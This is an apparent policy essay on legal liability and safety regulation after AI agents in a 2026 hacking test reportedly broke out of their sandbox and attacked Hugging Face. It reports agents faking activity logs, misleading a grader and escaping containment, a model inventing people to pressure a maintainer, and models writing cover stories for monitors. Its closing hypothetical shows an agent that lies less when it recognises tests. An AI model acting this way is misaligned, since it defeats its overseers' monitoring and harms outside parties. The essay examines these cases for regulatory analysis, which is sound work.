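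The computer crime law presents a different obstacle, because LASST must show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The alerts in May and June partly support that allegation. But OpenAI could have known that its agents had reached the internet, or that all models cheat, without knowing that the agents were inside a particular company's servers. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

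LASST must also show that the hack injured it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the state's medical association in 2023. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may prefer not to sue one, so some of these legal questions may never reach a judge.

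On 12 November four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking for a freeze on the development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the first named plaintiff, and its partners used the companies' warnings as evidence and allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". The claim that nobody can solve the problem helps these plaintiffs, because a fault that all developers share is a reason to sue them together. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence. No statute plainly forbids that, so their case looks weaker than LASST's. A day after they filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

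State attorneys general can act without waiting for a victim to sue. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to Altman that OpenAI had run its model "without reasonable controls or oversight". In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they attributed the danger to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and did not accept inability as an excuse. They told OpenAI to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so in a controlled way. They also told it to preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff who had recommended more safeguards. Those records could show which precautions OpenAI had considered and what it thought they would cost.

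Alabama followed with a subpoena in August. Florida, which had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, asked a court in September to block the development of models without independent oversight. Eight states, six of which had signed the August letter, filed new suits on 14 October. But Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so these suits may do little to decide who pays for misalignment.

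The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC can act against deceptive practices, so a company that admits a fault to Congress while advertising its product as dependable could face an enforcement action. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. If even the developer cannot tell when its model is deceiving people, consumers can hardly avoid the harm. Without a known fix, however, it is harder to say what the company must do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told a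 medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. An order about deceptive AI would probably have to name particular safeguards, such as monitoring.

### Proposals to change the rules

At the September hearing, Senator Hawley said that AI executives admit "our product is out of control" and immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). This was a caricature, since Altman had told senators in 2023 that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility. The day before the hearing, AI executives had also signed a White House document stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). But accepting responsibility in general is different from agreeing to pay for a particular loss.

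Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If a developer has said that its models have a known, unsolved fault, that is good evidence that it knew of the risk, though it could answer that it took the available precautions. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if they could still sue for negligence.

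Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to reach AI companies, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" without new legislation. He recommended strict liability when agents cause serious injury or death and, according to Liu, when they damage critical infrastructure. He also wanted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to let victims sue when an AI agent attacks them. The law already allows some private suits, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software. It also generally requires intent, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the question of whether it reaches a company whose agent acted without direct human instruction.

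Other proposals would change the rules for product claims or go further than Ohm. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against dangerous AI, has drafted a strict liability law for frontier developers that would also bar liability waivers and forced arbitration. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

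| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Would the lack of a fix help the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy | Reckless design | Only if it had taken the precautions available |
| Ohm | Serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Defects, with AI systems treated as products | Possibly, if the claimant needs an alternative design |
| Future of Life Institute | Harm from frontier AI, without proof of fault | No |

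OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress and wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI did not say whether such a law should make developers pay for harm they could not have prevented. Several Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. Strict liability would raise American developers' costs, but a Chinese developer that sold in the United States could face the same claims. People harmed by the Chinese developer might find it harder to collect, however.

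*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) offers a compromise for people who distrust new regulation. The draft would reinforce the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. Courts could then work out what reasonable care requires as safeguards improve. But they can do this only if victims sue and don't settle, and each case takes years. A ruling on the tests of July 2026 might come after developers had replaced the models and safeguards it described.

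## What safety laws can require when the problem is unsolved

Courts decide who pays for harm after it has happened. A legislature can set duties beforehand, but those duties are harder to choose if nobody can solve misalignment. Legislators' four broad choices are to wait for research, require steps such as testing and reporting (process duties), set a result that a model must achieve (an outcome standard), or forbid some training or deployment until a developer shows that it is safe.

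### What the industry-wide claim implies for each choice

A legislator who accepts the industry-wide claim has a reason to wait, because a rule written before anyone understands a fault may require the wrong thing. But waiting too long leaves society exposed to serious risks, a problem that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma".

Critics of the companies reply that much of what went wrong in July 2026 was not a scientific problem. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter signed by dozens of organisations, attributes the hack to "decisions OpenAI made". OpenAI designed the test environment, set the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards. The letter also says that OpenAI determined the system's capabilities, which overstates the company's control, because developers don't fully choose what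 training produces. But a legislature can regulate the other decisions before the technical problem is solved.

Process duties fit the industry-wide claim because, as Casper and colleagues argue, they are most useful when a risk is poorly understood. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) calls for compulsory incident reports that cover training and testing, preserved logs, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for dangerous internal tests. The objection to process duties is that a company can follow every step and still release a deceptive model.

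A law could limit how often a model misbehaves. Some models might meet that standard, whereas a ban on all deception seems unfair if no developer can comply with it. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, four of the eight models would have failed a 5 percent limit on attempts to deliver malicious code. Calling the problem industry-wide obscures this option because it describes all eight models as having the same fault. However, models can recognise tests and may behave better during them, which would make such a limit less reliable.

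If no company can make its models safe, a legislator might reasonably conclude that no company should train stronger ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and some others have called for a pause, according to Mission Local. Representative Ro Khanna blames the OpenAI incident on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards high-scoring answers, and wants a federal institute to regulate it. But if a ban lasts until a developer proves its model safe, and no test can prove that, the ban could last indefinitely. The state attorneys general avoided this problem in August when they told OpenAI to stop advanced hacking tests until it could run them in a controlled way. OpenAI could meet that condition by improving its test environment, even if its models remained misaligned.

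### The 2024 debate over SB 1047

Two years before the hack, California's legislators heard the argument that the science was immature. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

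In a July 2024 letter about the bill, Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to prescribe precautions, and that officials might be wrong about which ones worked. It wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, when a court could consider how good the company's safety plan had been. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California called its concerns "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

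Anthropic had a good argument against letting officials choose between training methods. The argument was less persuasive against audits or a shutdown switch, because a company can switch off a computer without understanding the model running on it.

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. He was running for Congress at the time and stood to benefit from being right, but the bill's definition of a safety incident did include a model acting without a user's request, if this increased the risk of critical harm. It is much more doubtful that the bill would have prevented the hack. A shutdown switch helps only if somebody sees a reason to use it, and OpenAI's staff did not connect their agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

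### What California's SB 53 says about deception

Wiener's next bill became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and business groups opposed it, preferring a national policy, while Anthropic supported it because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). According to the California State Assembly, one draft required annual outside audits but delayed them to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

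California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company handles the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise about each.

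All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, can count even if no one was hurt. It has its own conditions, which can be checked one at a time against the July hack.

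| Condition | What happened in July 2026 | Does it seem to be met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their activity logs and tried to mislead an automated grader | Probably |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior" | The agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures hacking | Yes, on a literal reading |
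| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents attacked a company without human supervision; no deaths or injuries are known | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

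KQED reads the exception more broadly than it is worded. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. If every test counted, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did before release. Companies would have a reason to run fewer tests for deception if they had to report every successful one. The exception sensibly prevents this, and it can do so without covering deception that the testers didn't expect.

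The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is a better reason for not reporting the hack. The law's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a cyberattack by an unsupervised model and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the potential harm must be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Reasonable people could disagree about whether stealing test answers from Hugging Face demonstrated such a risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. A company could therefore defend not reporting fairly easily.

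If the hack had counted, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after linking its agents to the attack. It told the public on 21 July, so the reporting duty would have added little. Reports about the earlier incidents in May and June could have been more useful, because officials might have learned of the message board before the attack. But it is less clear that those incidents involved deceiving OpenAI.

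The clause also has gaps that don't depend on how officials interpret it. When Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, it deceived an outsider rather than its developer, so the clause would not apply. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes equally capable models that took less computing to train.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, becoming the first major developer to seek changes to the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its amendment would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack, which had embarrassed OpenAI, but not deception that stays inside a company. For example, the amendment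 would not cover a model that wrote a false cover story for its monitors, as employees later said some unreleased models had done.

### Whether companies have to keep their own promises

SB 53's most important duty on misalignment may be that a company must follow its own framework. Fortune (2026) reports an early dispute over this duty, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that Casar's office later asked about. OpenAI read the framework as not requiring those safeguards. The dispute shows a difficulty with letting companies write their own rules, since they also get to interpret them first.

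A company can also change its rules. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but SB 53 does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points.

Breaking the law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

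SB 53 also applies to what companies tell legislators. It forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The wording does not limit this to published documents. A witness could safely testify, truthfully, that nobody has solved deception, but would be taking a risk by saying that the company had its models under control when internal tests showed otherwise. The constitutional protection for lobbying that limited the tobacco case might also apply to such testimony.

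Legislators may not see the evidence they need to catch such a statement. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Ziosi defends the general approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and the government checks them. Ziosi also wants California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

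California has begun to address the shortage of AI auditors it had in 2025. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI that includes independent verification organisations. If the framework works, the shortage will be a weaker reason to leave compulsory audits out of the next version of SB 53.

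### How New York narrowed its law

New York's RAISE Act originally would have required companies to report a broader range of incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

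The July hack would have fit that definition much more easily, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face and the controls meant to keep them off the internet had failed. Nobody would have had to establish whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. A developer could still have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had increased.

New York replaced this definition before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same deception clause as California, with the same exception for tests. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert. If the law had been in force at the time of the hack in July, the answer would probably have been the same as in California.

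New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2028, and the act lets the state make further rules. Illinois has also passed a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The requirements in all three states are mostly procedural.

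### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show they comply. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It names four risks that every signatory must consider, including loss of control (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes.

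Under the code, appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is stricter than industry custom, but a company can meet it while a problem is unsolved, because the code requires the best available method and does not require the company to eliminate deception. If reading models' reasoning during tests is the best available way to catch an attack, a company that does not do it would have to explain why, even if no monitor catches everything.

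The standard can also become stricter without a new law, because signatories should use better ways to detect deception once they exist. The weakness is that somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and the developers know most about it. They also set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, although they must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

Two other provisions make the industry-wide claim a reason for precautions. Signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are not yet sufficient to assess a risk fully. They must also reassess their frameworks if a serious incident or near miss involving their own models "or similar models" is likely to indicate that one of their own models poses an unacceptable risk. If OpenAI is right that reward hacking is present in all frontier models, the Hugging Face hack gave every signatory a reason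 to check its framework.

What a company must report is less clear, because the code leaves the criteria for serious incidents open, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Samwald and colleagues did anticipate one of the problems of July, that evidence about an incident may be scattered or lost by the time a company recognises it. Signatories are therefore supposed to keep relevant records before anything serious happens. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

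The July hack may become the first important test of these rules. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The hack happened about three weeks before those powers took effect, but the underlying duties had applied for almost a year.

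Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover the tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The act does exclude research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption protects OpenAI's unreleased research model better than it protects GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

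The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as testing done to gather data outside a laboratory. OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test its agents on the real internet. The Commission could answer that the agents were in fact acting on other people's systems. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, a company that accidentally loses control of an experiment will be in a better legal position than one that openly planned a trial with safeguards. The code was meant to have signatories manage risks throughout development, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the act's scope.

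### Proposals in Congress

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in September 2025, well before the hack. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers including loss of control and scheming. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

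The bill requires developers to take part in testing before they deploy a model, which makes it resemble a licensing system. But a model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale unless Congress later passed stricter rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's approach suits an unsolved problem better than its critics might assume, because it doesn't ask developers to prove that a model is safe. It would give the government test results that companies now control. Its daily fine equals California's maximum fine for a whole violation.

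The Senate Commerce Committee has been discussing a different approach in bipartisan talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in mid-September, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, fearing the result would let the industry police itself. According to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump at the end of that month and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

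OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August, then supported talks in September that critics considered too weak. These positions are compatible because OpenAI has long preferred national rules. But when a company says it supports regulation, legislators need to ask which duties it would accept and who would check that it meets them.

Amodei gave a more detailed answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

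This goes further than the other American proposals because it applies before a model is sold. The models that worried employees in November had not been released, so a rule that applied only to sales would not have covered them. The waiting period would give evaluators time to look for faults, but 60 days is not long. OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its agents with the Hugging Face hack after one of its teams first noticed an agent on the message board, so a 60-day wait would have left little time to respond.

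Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, since it would bind whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give its rivals time to catch up. People who want a pause object that the plan is too weak, because a developer could wait 90 days, find no fix and carry on.

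| Law or proposal | Could a bad test result stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework says so | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework says so | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, under the developer's own criteria or by order of the Commission | Enforcement powers since August 2026; investigations planned |
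| Hawley and Blumenthal | Not by itself | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted |
| Senate Commerce talks | Not settled | No law enacted |
| Amodei's outline | Yes, the government could block risky training | A proposal, not a bill |

### One deceptive agent under two laws

Suppose a supplier tests its repair agent on 1,000 requests, and the agent knowingly logs eight plumber visits that never happened, a failure rate of 0.8 percent. The supplier cannot train the agent to stop, but locking the visit log would prevent nine in ten false entries.

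One state has a process duty like California's. The supplier promises in its framework to lock the log whenever an agent invents visits in more than 0.5 percent of requests, so it has to lock the log before selling this agent. If it doesn't, the state can fine it before a tenant's pipes freeze. But the supplier can also comply with the law by raising its threshold to 1 percent and publishing a justification, then sell the agent with the log open. A landlord with 20,000 requests a winter would then get about 160 false visits.

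A neighbouring state has an outcome standard under which no agent may invent more than one visit per 1,000 requests, or 0.1 percent, and the supplier cannot change the limit. The effect depends on what the inspectors test. If they test the agent together with its safeguards, locking the log cuts the rate to 0.08 percent and the agent passes. The landlord then gets about 16 false visits instead of 160, although the agent's tendency to deceive is unchanged. If the inspectors test the agent alone, the supplier has to cut the agent's own rate of deception to an eighth of its current level, and may have nothing to sell for years.

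Proving that an agent meets such a low limit is also difficult. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, inspectors would need about 3,000 requests in a row without a false visit. An agent with a true rate of 0.08 percent would have only a 9 percent chance of managing that:

(1 − 0.0008)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

The inspectors would therefore reject a satisfactory agent about nine times in ten, unless they used a much larger test or accepted more doubt.

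A further problem is that a deceptive agent could pass the inspection and still break the limit in use. Suppose it recognises half of the inspectors' 1,000 test requests as tests and never lies in those. If it produces eight false visits in the other 500, it is lying in 1.6 percent of the requests it believes are real. At that rate, with the log locked, the landlord would get about 32 false visits in a winter, while the standard allows 20.

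The state with only an outcome standard might not find out. If it also required suppliers to count complaints, check a sample of visits with tenants and report the totals, inspectors could compare the rate in use with the rate in the test. A gap between the two would show that the test had not measured the agent's real behaviour. The state could then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the agent without knowing why it lies.
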